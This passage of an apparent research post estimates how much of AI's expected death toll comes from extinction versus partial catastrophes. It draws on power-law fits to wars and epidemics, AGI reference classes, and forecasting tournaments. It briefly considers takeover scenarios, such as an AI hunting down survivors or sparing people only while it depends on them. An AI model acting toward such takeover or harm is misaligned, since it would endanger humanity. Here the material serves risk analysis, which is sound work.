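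Cirillo and Taleb fit the tail to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. The shape parameter is 1.62, or a tail index of about 0.62. Reversing the transformation gives an average toll of 20.1 million for epidemics in the tail, compared with 13.9 million in the data. The estimate is higher because the fitted curve includes pandemics worse than any so far. Corral recalculated the average with the same method and got 26.5 million, so it is sensitive to details of the fit.

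The shape parameter has a standard error of 0.52, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.6. This corresponds to a tail index between about 0.4 and 1.7. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether the index is above or below 1.

Cirillo and Taleb tested the result by changing every toll at random by up to 20% and, separately, by removing up to seven epidemics. The estimates still pointed to an index below 1. These tests address errors in the historical figures but not the choice of curve, and Corral found that a lognormal could describe the same epidemics equally well.

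#### A check from a larger dataset

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of which have known death tolls. They excluded later epidemics because vaccines and modern treatment changed how outbreaks end. Their tail index is 0.71, close to Cirillo and Taleb's, and the estimate was robust to random changes of up to 50% in the recorded intensities.

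The two figures measure different things. Marani and colleagues analyse intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of world population, because it has no fixed upper limit. A long, mild epidemic can kill more people than a short, intense one, so an index for intensity can't simply replace an index for total deaths. The datasets also overlap, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent.

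Their data contain nothing close to extinction either. They put the intensity of the 1918 influenza pandemic at 0.57% of humanity a year and estimate that an event at least as intense now occurs about once in 880 years. Reaching 100% a year means extending the curve to an intensity 175 times that of 1918. Another commenter on Grilo's analysis reported that a power law with a cutoff fits this dataset well, because the dataset contains fewer very severe pandemics than a pure power law predicts. The curve with a cutoff gives a much lower probability of extreme tolls.

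The evidence on epidemics therefore supports a heavy tail up to about a third of humanity, but not any particular probability of extinction.

### Published exponents for wars and terrorism

Cirillo and Taleb found a much heavier tail for wars than Grilo did. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they examined 565 armed conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The tail was so heavy that the average appeared to be infinite, which means a tail index of 1 or less. They write that if the average really were infinite, the end of humanity would be just a matter of time.

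Other researchers have estimated exponents for the size of wars relative to population. Roberts and Turcotte found 1.28 for 119 wars from 1495 to 1973, and 1.4 for a different set of 118 wars from 1816 to 1980. Newman got 1.80 from the second set, so the difference from 1.4 comes from how the data were analysed. For terrorism, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found an exponent of 2.4 in more than 13,000 attacks.

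Jacob Steinhardt uses a broader sample in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, combining wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Above that size, catastrophes that kill ten times the share of humanity are about ten times rarer, which is a tail index of 1.

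Comparing the published numbers requires converting them to the same parameter. The tail index is the density exponent minus one, and it is also the reciprocal of the shape parameter.

| Data | Published figure | What it is | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, 1495–1973 (Roberts and Turcotte) | 1.28 | Density exponent | 0.28 |
| Wars, 1816–1980 (Roberts and Turcotte) | 1.4 | Density exponent | 0.4 |
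| Wars, 1816–1980 (Newman) | 1.80 | Density exponent | 0.80 |
| Terrorist attacks (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch) | 2.4 | Density exponent | 1.4 |
| Epidemic deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) | 1.62 | Shape parameter | 0.62 |
| Epidemic intensity (Marani and colleagues) | 1.40 | Shape parameter | 0.71 |
| Catastrophes above 1% of humanity (Steinhardt) | 1 | Tail index | 1 |

Every index for wars is below 1, as is the 0.41 that Hanson uses. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo discusses a power law fitted to past wars. It gives a 1 in 200 chance that a war becomes at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance that it kills at least 8 billion. If the Second World War killed about 17 million combatants, the second threshold is 240 times as high but only 17 times less likely to be reached, which implies an index of about 0.5. Grilo thinks this curve greatly overstates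 the risk because the real tail eventually falls faster.

For terrorism, by contrast, the index is 1.4, so smaller attacks account for most expected deaths. But the density exponent has drifted between about 1.75 and 2.75 over the decades, so the index, which is one less, has been both above and below 1.

#### How the choice reverses the answer for AI

Grilo has applied a power law for war deaths to AI. In an online discussion, one participant said a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would be acceptable for each new GPT model, and another converted this into 800,000 expected deaths. Grilo replied that smaller disasters would raise the expected total to 67.6 million, assuming that AI deaths have the same tail index as war deaths, which he put at 1.60.

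None of the war studies in the table has a tail index near 1.60. But if 1.60 were a density exponent, it would fall between Roberts and Turcotte's 1.4 and Newman's 1.80, so Grilo may have mistaken a density exponent for a tail index. In that case, the index should be 0.60. The next table repeats his calculation with both values, keeping the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 and counting any toll above 8 billion as 8 billion.

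| | Tail index 1.60 | Tail index 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest disaster on the curve | 25.3 million deaths | 1,700 deaths |
| Expected deaths | 66 million | 2 million |
| Share from disasters that kill over 10% of humanity | 11% | 76% |
| Share from extinction | 1.2% | 40% |

The probability of extinction is the same in both columns, but extinction's share of expected deaths rises from about 1% to 40%. The left-hand column also oddly implies that a new AI model would be certain to kill at least 25.3 million people, because the curve starts at that number of deaths with a probability of 1.

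Grilo could defend a high index without relying on published exponents, because his own fit to the worst years of conflict is even steeper. He also expects the AI tail to fall faster than a power law at some point, which would shift expected deaths further towards smaller disasters. But that argument depends on the 32 years dominated by the 17th century, and it assumes that AI disasters resemble wars.

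### Whether AI belongs with past disasters

One objection to this assumption is that no past war or epidemic involved an opponent more capable than humanity. Grilo replies that people often give too little weight to history, and that raising the estimated chance of extinction by enough orders of magnitude to matter would require extraordinary evidence. He adds that the data still point to a tiny risk even though weapons improved greatly between 1400 and 2000.

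The improvement in weapons is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nuclear weapons existed for only 56 of the 601 years and states used them in war in only one of those years. Most of the wars in the record were fought with swords, muskets and artillery, so it contains little information about wars fought with the most destructive weapons. The forum post *How bad could a war get?* finds no strong reason for an upper limit on deaths in a war with AI commanders or autonomous weapons. The absence of a known limit doesn't make an extreme death toll likely, but it weakens the case for extrapolating the steep historical curve to future wars.

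In the discussion of his earlier post, Grilo accepted part of the objection. His preferred estimate of the chance of extinction from war was then about 6 in 100 trillion a year, and he agreed that a figure that low wouldn't make sense for extinction caused by AI. He said he would assess that as an AI risk, separately from wars between great powers. His argument about AI therefore provides only a low starting point based on history and leaves open how much to adjust it.

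Steinhardt looks for common features of past catastrophes. He argues that a new technology is not enough to raise the risk much, because people have invented many technologies and none has yet caused a catastrophe on his definition. The main causes were large natural events, organisms that copy themselves and spread among victims with no defences, and coordinated groups of people seeking land or power. AI has several of these features. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, and developers could train AI systems to coordinate in far larger groups than humans can. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to a 5% base rate for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity within 25 years. The forecast covers partial catastrophes and worse, but gives no separate probability for extinction.

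### What a record without extinctions can show

No historical record could include human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. Even ignoring this, 601 years of survival is weak evidence about small risks. If the annual chance of extinction were 0.5%, humanity would still last that long about 5% of the time, and at 0.01% it would do so 94% of the time. Survival alone can't distinguish an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 9 in a trillion, so all the extra precision comes from the fitted curve.

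Defenders of the historical approach can reply that history also records no disaster that killed half of humanity, even though people would have survived to record one. The Black Death came closest among the events in Cirillo and Taleb's data. This reply is strong if extinction would be a larger version of the same kind of disaster, but much weaker if it would come from a process with no smaller versions.

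#### Beyond the range of the data

In *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi criticises the habit of extending power laws to disasters that kill most of humanity, and names Hanson as an example. He and his co-authors had tested 24 quantities that other researchers believed followed power laws. They rejected a power law outright for seven, but could rule out a lognormal for only one. A lognormal and some other curves fit the data on wars slightly better than a power law did, though there were too few wars to tell which was right. These alternatives usually make extreme events much rarer than a power law does.

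Shalizi's criticism supports Grilo's doubts about heavy tails, but it applies equally to Grilo's own figure, which also comes from extending a power law, in this case from years when under 1% of humanity was killed to a year when everyone is. The problem is worse for terrorism. Extending the published curve gives about a 3 in a billion chance that an attack causes extinction within 50 years, but such an attack would kill more than a million times as many people as the deadliest one in the data. Many natural quantities follow a power law over a wide range and then depart from it. River floods, for example, can't grow beyond what the landscape can hold.

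A curve can also flatten beyond the data, as it would with "dragon kings". One critic of Grilo argued that a powerful new technology could produce them. Grilo answered that his war data already contain a flatter stretch, between about 0.01% and 0.1% of humanity, and that the curve still falls steeply after it. He added that giving dragon kings enough weight to make the extreme tail dominate would assume the conclusion.

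He is right that the possibility of a flatter tail shows nothing about its probability, but giving it almost no weight is also an assumption.

The commenter who objected to annual data also distrusted any probability this small. Grilo had earlier estimated that war would cause extinction about once in 15 trillion years, and the commenter argued that no reasonable amount of evidence could change the mind of anyone who accepted that estimate. Even slight confidence in a rival model that gave extinction a higher probability would outweigh it.

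### Other reference classes for AI

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Wars and epidemics are only two of the possible classes for AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff considers several others for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. Depending on how he chooses and combines the classes, the starting probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

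| Reference class | Average estimate over 50 years | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | Near 0 to 58.5% |
| Harm from existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0 to 0.10% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

The average estimates are means that Freitas-Groff weighted by his own judgement. He gives the most weight to the arrival of more capable species, followed by other proposed causes of extinction. These two classes differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

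The species class has an advantage over human history because people can observe the extinction of other species. About half of megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight living great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the others caused no extinctions. Dividing by eight lowers the figure from 50% to 6.25%, and dividing instead by about 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11%. The result therefore depends on whether AGI is more like humans or like a typical clever animal.

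In Steinhardt's account of extinctions, most predators don't wipe out their prey, because their own numbers fall when food becomes scarce. Humans could hunt some species to extinction because they had other things to eat. By analogy, an AI has a reason to keep people alive while it needs them to run its power stations, but not once it can run an economy alone. This suggests that the comparison with humans fits an AI better once it no longer depends on people.

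For earlier inventions, Freitas-Groff counts technologies that an observer might reasonably have feared would end humanity. He starts from a prior centred on 50% and updates it on the fact that none did. After *n* such technologies, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

1 / (2 + 2*n*)

With ten technologies, this is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. The formula never reaches zero, and with so few cases the starting assumption largely determines the answer. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the result as something like an upper bound, because it leaves out other evidence, including humanity's long survival.

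Estimates of extinction risk based on other proposed causes, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, are low. Freitas-Groff thinks they are probably too low for AGI. Killing every person by accident is difficult, but an AI with goals might search for survivors.

There are too few deaths from existing AI systems to fit a curve, though these systems might seem the most relevant class. Freitas-Groff tried fitting normal, lognormal and power-law distributions to deaths in the AI Incident Database. The normal and lognormal curves put the annual chance that AI kills 8 billion people at essentially zero, while the power laws put it between about 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and he warns readers to treat all these extrapolations with great scepticism.

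Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer one set of cases with another. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparisons someone must accept to reach a high or low estimate. His range is wide enough to allow either answer on whether extinction dominates expected deaths. If smaller AI disasters contribute 6 million expected deaths, as in the worked example, extinction accounts for 12% of the total if its probability is 1 in 10,000 and more than 99% if it is 1 in 6.

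## What published forecasts imply about expected deaths

Most surveys about AI disasters ask only how likely extinction is, so they don't show how many deaths to expect from smaller disasters. Estimating extinction's share of expected deaths requires at least two forecasts from the same people, for disasters of different sizes.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The others were experts, including about 30 on AI. Participants worked in teams and tried to persuade one another, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report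 that neither group changed the other's views much.

The organisers asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and the chance of AI extinction, in which fewer than 5,000 people remain. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the medians for 2100. Almost any extinction would also be a catastrophe, so the difference between the two answers is roughly the chance of a catastrophe without extinction.

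| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, including extinction | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Difference: partial catastrophe | 9% | 1.75% |

If partial catastrophes kill 30% of humanity on average, the experts' figures imply 240 million expected deaths from extinction (3% × 8 billion) and 216 million from partial catastrophes (9% × 30% × 8 billion). Extinction therefore accounts for 53% of the 456 million total.

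By the superforecasters' estimates, extinction contributes 30.4 million expected deaths (0.38% × 8 billion) and partial catastrophes contribute 42 million (1.75% × 30% × 8 billion), so extinction accounts for 42% of the total. The experts expect about six times as many deaths as the superforecasters, but extinction's share differs by only 11 percentage points between the two groups.

#### The average toll of a partial catastrophe

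The 30% is an assumption, because the organisers didn't ask how many people a partial catastrophe would kill. The formula used for Greenblatt's estimate shows how much it matters. With *C* for the chance of a catastrophe, *E* for the chance of extinction and *m* for the average partial toll, extinction's share is

*E* / (*E* + (*C* − *E*) × *m*)

which equals one half when *m* = *E* / (*C* − *E*). That is 3/9, or 33%, for the experts and 0.38/1.75, or 22%, for the superforecasters. If partial catastrophes kill more than that on average, they account for more expected deaths than extinction does.

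The forecasts are consistent with any average death toll between 10% and nearly 100% of humanity in catastrophes short of extinction. As that average rises from 10% to nearly 100%, extinction's share of the expected deaths falls from 77% to 25% for the experts and from 68% to 18% for the superforecasters. The next table shows a narrower range, based on an assumed shape for the distribution of death tolls between 10% and 100% of humanity.

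| Distribution of partial tolls | Average toll | Extinction's share, experts | Extinction's share, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail index 1.6 | 20% | 62% | 51% |
| Power law, tail index 1 | 26% | 57% | 46% |
| Power law, tail index 0.6 | 30% | 52% | 42% |
| Every toll equally likely | 55% | 38% | 28% |

With a power law, extinction accounts for most of the experts' expected deaths if the index is above about 0.4, and most of the superforecasters' if it is above about 1.4. Most of the published indices for wars and epidemics lie between those two values. If the index for AI catastrophes did too, most expected deaths would come from extinction under the experts' forecasts and from partial catastrophes under the superforecasters'. Greenblatt's average of 35% can't show which source accounts for more deaths, because it covers every takeover short of extinction, including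 those that kill few people.

The threshold of 5,000 survivors also matters. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people alive, so the tournament's questions would class it with disasters that kill 15%. If a fifth of the experts' partial catastrophes kill 99% of people and the rest kill 20%, extinction accounts for 48% of expected deaths, but disasters that kill at least 95% account for 77%. Counting only extinction would then understate how much near-total disasters contribute to expected deaths.

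Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the superforecasters' low probability of extinction means they see a substantial chance of AI killing many people but not everyone. He suggests three ways this could happen: humanity might win a war against AI, AI might help terrorists build a biological weapon, or a victorious AI might let the survivors live. A biological attack might kill barely 10% of humanity, while a war for control of the world could kill most people.

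#### Earlier dates and better predictors

Participants also gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050. For dates after 2030, the Institute rewarded them partly through reciprocal scoring, in which each person predicts the other participants' forecasts and scores better for coming close. The bottom two rows give the median forecasts of the best-scoring fifth of each group.

| Forecast | Catastrophe | Extinction | Average partial toll at which the two are equal | Extinction's share if that toll is 30% |
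|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% | 17% |
| Experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 28% | 48% |
| Experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 33% | 53% |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% | 12.5% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 22% | 42% |
| Best-scoring experts, by 2100 | 3% | 0.24% | 9% | 22% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters, by 2100 | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% | 14% |

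Where the fourth column is below 10%, the smallest toll that counts as a partial catastrophe, partial catastrophes account for more expected deaths than extinction does, whatever their average toll. This is true of both groups' forecasts for 2030, the superforecasters' forecasts for 2050, and the forecasts for 2100 by the best scorers in both groups.

Extinction accounts for a larger share of expected deaths in longer-range forecasts, possibly because participants thought early AI systems might be able to cause a catastrophe but not kill all the survivors. Two people can therefore cite the tournament and reach opposite conclusions if one considers the next few decades and the other considers the whole century.

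The best scorers' forecasts are limited evidence for partial catastrophes, because nobody has shown that people who predict others' forecasts well also predict AI disasters well over such long periods. The best-scoring groups contained only 16 superforecasters and five experts. Superforecasters also earned their higher scores by predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

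The forecasts also predate ChatGPT. Alexander points out that the median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $63 million in 2023. When the Institute followed up with a few participants in May 2023, most kept their forecasts.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median forecast of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Hadshar gives no matching figure for catastrophes, so extinction's share of expected deaths could have risen or fallen. It would rise only if the chance of extinction grew by a larger factor than the chance of a partial catastrophe.

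### Metaculus and other kinds of disaster

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, have answered similar questions about several kinds of disaster. Metaculus defines a catastrophe as a fall in population of at least 10% within five years. A near-extinction also requires a fall of at least 95% within 25 years. The forecasts below are for 2100 and date from September 2023. They give more weight to forecasters with better track records. The last two columns count near-extinction as the death of everyone.

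| Cause | Catastrophe | Near-extinction | Near-extinction's share if partial toll is 10% | Share if partial toll is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 92% | 56% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 18% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 33% | 5% |

For AI, near-extinction is more likely than a partial catastrophe (3.39% against 2.77%) and would kill more people, so it accounts for most expected deaths however many people a partial catastrophe kills on average. For nuclear war and engineered pathogens, partial catastrophes account for most expected deaths, whatever their average death toll. If partial catastrophes kill 30% of people on average, near-extinction accounts for 80% of expected deaths from AI, 7% from nuclear war and 14% from pathogens.

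The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also treated AI as different from nuclear war. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 people. They thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity, but about five times as likely to leave fewer than 5,000 people. Alexander, like Freitas-Groff, suggests that an AI could hunt down survivors.

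The AI forecasts on Metaculus had roughly doubled since June 2022, when they were 3.06% for catastrophe and 1.56% for near-extinction. Because both rose by about the same proportion, near-extinction's share of expected deaths hardly changed. If catastrophes short of near-extinction kill 30% of people on average, that share rose from 78% to 80%. News that makes AI seem more dangerous can therefore greatly increase expected deaths without changing which disasters cause most of them.

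#### An unstable conditional forecast

The extreme tail's share of expected deaths depends on the probability that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. Tamay asks for this probability in *Ragnarök Question Series*, and the median answer has changed a great deal.

| Number of forecasters | Median answer | Near-extinction's share if partial toll is 30% |
|---|---|---|
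| 226 | 68% | 88% |
| 230 | 57% | 82% |
| 241 | 45% | 73% |

The mean answer was 60% with 226 forecasters, and Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* shows a mean of 55.5% with 230. Even if all four new forecasters had answered 0%, a simple average would have fallen only to 59%. Some earlier forecasters must have changed their answers, or the site must give recent answers more weight. Either way, a few people can change the forecast a lot.

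At 45%, near-extinction still accounts for most expected deaths unless partial catastrophes kill more than 82% of humanity on average. The spread of opinion is a bigger problem, since Metaculus, with 241 forecasters, shows a range of 13% to 86% around the median. If partial catastrophes kill 30% of humanity on average, near-extinction accounts for 33% of expected deaths at the bottom of that range and 95% at the top.

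Other Metaculus forecasts affect the number of expected deaths from AI catastrophes but not near-extinction's 88% share of them. When the conditional forecast stood at 68%, forecasters gave a 30% chance that the population would fall by a tenth within a five-year period before 2100, and a 37% chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives an 11% chance of an AI catastrophe, nearly twice the 2023 figure. Halving either number would halve the expected deaths.

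In the tournament, the corresponding conditional probability was 25% for experts (3% divided by 12%) and 18% for superforecasters. Part of the gap between the tournament and Metaculus may come from their different thresholds, since a disaster with 100 million survivors counts as a near-extinction on Metaculus but as a partial catastrophe in the tournament. The participants also differ, and Alexander suggests that Metaculus is especially popular with people who already worry about existential risk.

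### A wider range of outcomes

In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that after eight weeks the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

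The definition of existential catastrophe in these forecasts covered extinction and any collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps humanity below 1 million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that killed 7 billion people and left the other billion prosperous would not count. The forecasts therefore omit most deaths from partial catastrophes.

Participants also gave forecasts for a wider set of outcomes by 2100.

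| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| Humans use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Any bad outcome on the list, including extinction | 35% | 7.6% |

The bottom row adds disasters that halve the population and outcomes in which average well-being falls below 4 on a ten-point scale. Some of that probability involves no deaths, since people can be miserable without dying. The row's total doesn't separate outcomes with deaths from those without, but it still limits what the forecasts can imply about expected deaths.

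The sceptics' forecasts for the three kinds of extinction add up to 0.06%. A 0.12% chance of losing half of humanity would contribute as many expected deaths, and that is only about a sixtieth of the remaining 7.5 percentage points. Partial catastrophes therefore account for most of the sceptics' expected deaths unless almost all of the remainder is low well-being without mass death. Some sceptics did expect deaths, and took seriously a collapse of civilisation through wars or other deadly events, after which humanity recovers.

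The concerned group gives extinction a total probability of 15.5% and all the other outcomes on the list 19.5%. Those other outcomes would have to kill 79% of humanity on average to match extinction's expected deaths, and some of them kill nobody. Extinction therefore almost certainly accounts for most of the expected deaths implied by this group's forecasts.

The two groups' probabilities differed by a factor of hundreds for extinction caused by AI itself, but by no more than about a factor of ten for the other outcomes. Their disagreement about which outcomes account for most expected deaths is therefore mostly about whether extinction is plausible at all, and much less about how likely AI is to do serious but limited harm. There were 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the figures show how each group's views fit together but not how common those views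 are.

### Recent surveys

The most recent severity forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
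|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts don't include a probability of extinction, so they aren't enough to calculate extinction's share of expected deaths. If partial catastrophes kill 30% of people on average, extinction accounts for half of the expected deaths from catastrophes when its probability is *C* × 0.3 / 1.3, where *C* is the probability of any catastrophe, including extinction. For catastrophes by 2100, that threshold is 0.46% with slow progress and 2.3% with rapid progress. The 2022 experts gave extinction a 3% probability without assuming either scenario.

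The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. This is far more likely than a catastrophe, but it could add few expected deaths. Even with slow progress, a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 contributes at least 8 million expected deaths, because a catastrophe kills at least 800 million people. At a 62% chance, the smaller event would have to kill about 13 million people on average to contribute as many.

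Participants disagreed about whether a catastrophe could grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protections before deaths reached that level.

Other recent surveys define severity in ways that can't be converted into deaths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-level scale of harm. For 18 of the 24, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if companies and governments take no further action. The chance for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

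A catastrophic outcome in that study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The last two need not kill anyone. Large financial losses may not be unusual. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and the Institute's median expert expected $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 21.5% by a million deaths, and also to add up the 24 risks, because one disaster could fall under several of them.

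Surveys of AI researchers concentrate on the worst outcomes. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts, a research group, randomly assigned researchers to different versions of a question about extinction-level outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The results show that researchers take such outcomes seriously, but not how likely they consider the death of a fifth or half of humanity.

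In February 2026, 59 people who work on AI safety gave a higher median estimate, a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, before a meeting of leaders in the field. This median can't be converted into expected deaths because the question combined the two outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment considerably more likely. The respondents also came from a community that already considers the risk high.

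### Why the shares are rough

The shares above compare extinction only with partial catastrophes, leaving out disasters that kill less than 10% of humanity and those that kill more slowly, such as one that kills 30% of people over 20 years. Each figure is therefore an upper bound on extinction's share, given the average toll it assumes for a partial catastrophe. Adding the worked example's 6 million deaths from smaller disasters lowers extinction's share from 53% to 52% for the tournament's experts and from 42% to 39% for its superforecasters. The correction is larger for people who expect fewer deaths from catastrophes.

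A group's medians may not match what any member believes. Suppose that three forecasters give the probabilities below and that partial catastrophes kill 30% of people on average.

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.8% | 93% |
| Second | 20% | 16% | 93% |
| Third | 10% | 0.5% | 15% |
| Group medians | 10% | 0.8% | 22% |

Two of the three people attribute nearly all expected deaths to extinction, but the medians imply that most would come from partial catastrophes, because the middle answer to each question comes from a different person. Using means would give yet another result. Real medians can also be inconsistent with each other. The 2023 sceptics' median chances of a bad outcome before 2100, from 2100 to 2200 and from 2200 to 3023 add up to 39.6%, but their median for the whole period was 30%.

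Wording can matter even more when probabilities are small. The tournament's organisers found that the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. Experts may be less suggestible, but participants received materials on AI risk that listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. If such examples influence answers about extinction more than answers about catastrophe, they change extinction's share of expected deaths.

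Finally, nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy is therefore to give extinction the lowest possible probability. Another replied that points awarded in 2100 hardly matter to people who will be dead by then anyway. The tournament used reciprocal scoring partly to avoid this problem, but that method rewards people for agreeing with the group even if the group is wrong.

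Shorter-term results don't yet favour either the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes plans to check, once the 2030 questions resolve, whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence for the lower forecast, because survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of AI extinction as under the experts' 3%.

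## How much the answer moves with the probability of extinction

Estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone range from below one in a million to well above 10%. Some of the differences between these estimates barely change the extreme tail's share of expected deaths, but others change whether the tail dominates.

Write *p* for the probability of a total outcome and *M* for the expected deaths from everything smaller, which the worked example called *q* and *S*. As before, the share of expected deaths from total outcomes is

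*pN* / (*pN* + *M*)

In the worked example, where *M* is 6 million, the share is 93% if *p* is 1%, 57% if *p* is 0.1% and 12% if *p* is 0.01%.

### Flat and steep parts of the curve

The ratio of expected deaths from extinction to all other expected deaths is *pN* / *M*, so it falls tenfold whenever *p* does. It is about 13 to 1 when *p* is 1%, 1.3 to 1 when *p* is 0.1%, and 0.13 to 1 when *p* is 0.01%. Plotted against *p* on a logarithmic scale, extinction's share of expected deaths follows an S-shaped curve.

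Near the top of the S-shaped curve, large disagreements about *p* barely change extinction's share of expected deaths. The share is 99% if *p* is 10% and 93% if *p* is 1%, even though total expected deaths fall from 806 million to 86 million. The curve is also flat at the bottom. If *p* is one in a million, the share is 0.13%, and lowering *p* to one in a trillion reduces it by less than 0.13 percentage points.

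The share rises from 10% to 90% as *p* rises from 0.008% to 0.68%, passing 50% at the break-even probability of 0.075%. Doubling *p* from 0.05% to 0.1% raises the share from 40% to 57%, which reverses the conclusion, but doubling it from 1% to 2% raises the share only from 93% to 96%.

Many arguments about the probability of doom concern probabilities high enough that changing them barely affects the answer. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model in which several layers of protection keep AI from destroying humanity. He argues that for someone with no idea whether the layers will hold, the probability of doom is higher than it first seems, because the layers are related. For example, if each of four layers has a 50% chance of failing, all four fail 6% of the time if they are independent and 50% of the time if they always fail together. Doom is about eight times as likely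 in the second case, but with *M* at 6 million, total outcomes account for at least about 99% of expected deaths in both.

### More deaths from smaller disasters

If we replace the 5% chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people with a 10% chance of one that kills a billion, the new disaster contributes 100 million expected deaths. The small accidents still contribute 1 million, so *M* rises from 6 million to 101 million. The break-even probability, *M* / *N*, rises from 0.075% to about 1.3%.

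| Probability of a total outcome | Its share if *M* is 6 million | Its share if *M* is 101 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 89% |
| 3% | 98% | 70% |
| 1% | 93% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 57% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 12% | 0.8% |

The curve has the same shape, but each point on it now corresponds to a *p* about 17 times as high. A 1% chance of extinction, which was well within the flat part in the original example, is now on the steep part, slightly below break-even. The tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38% has also moved from above break-even to below it.

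The break-even probability is also the expected share of humanity that smaller disasters would kill. So it can't exceed the chance that at least one happens, and it is usually much lower because most of them would kill only a small part of humanity.

### An uncertain probability

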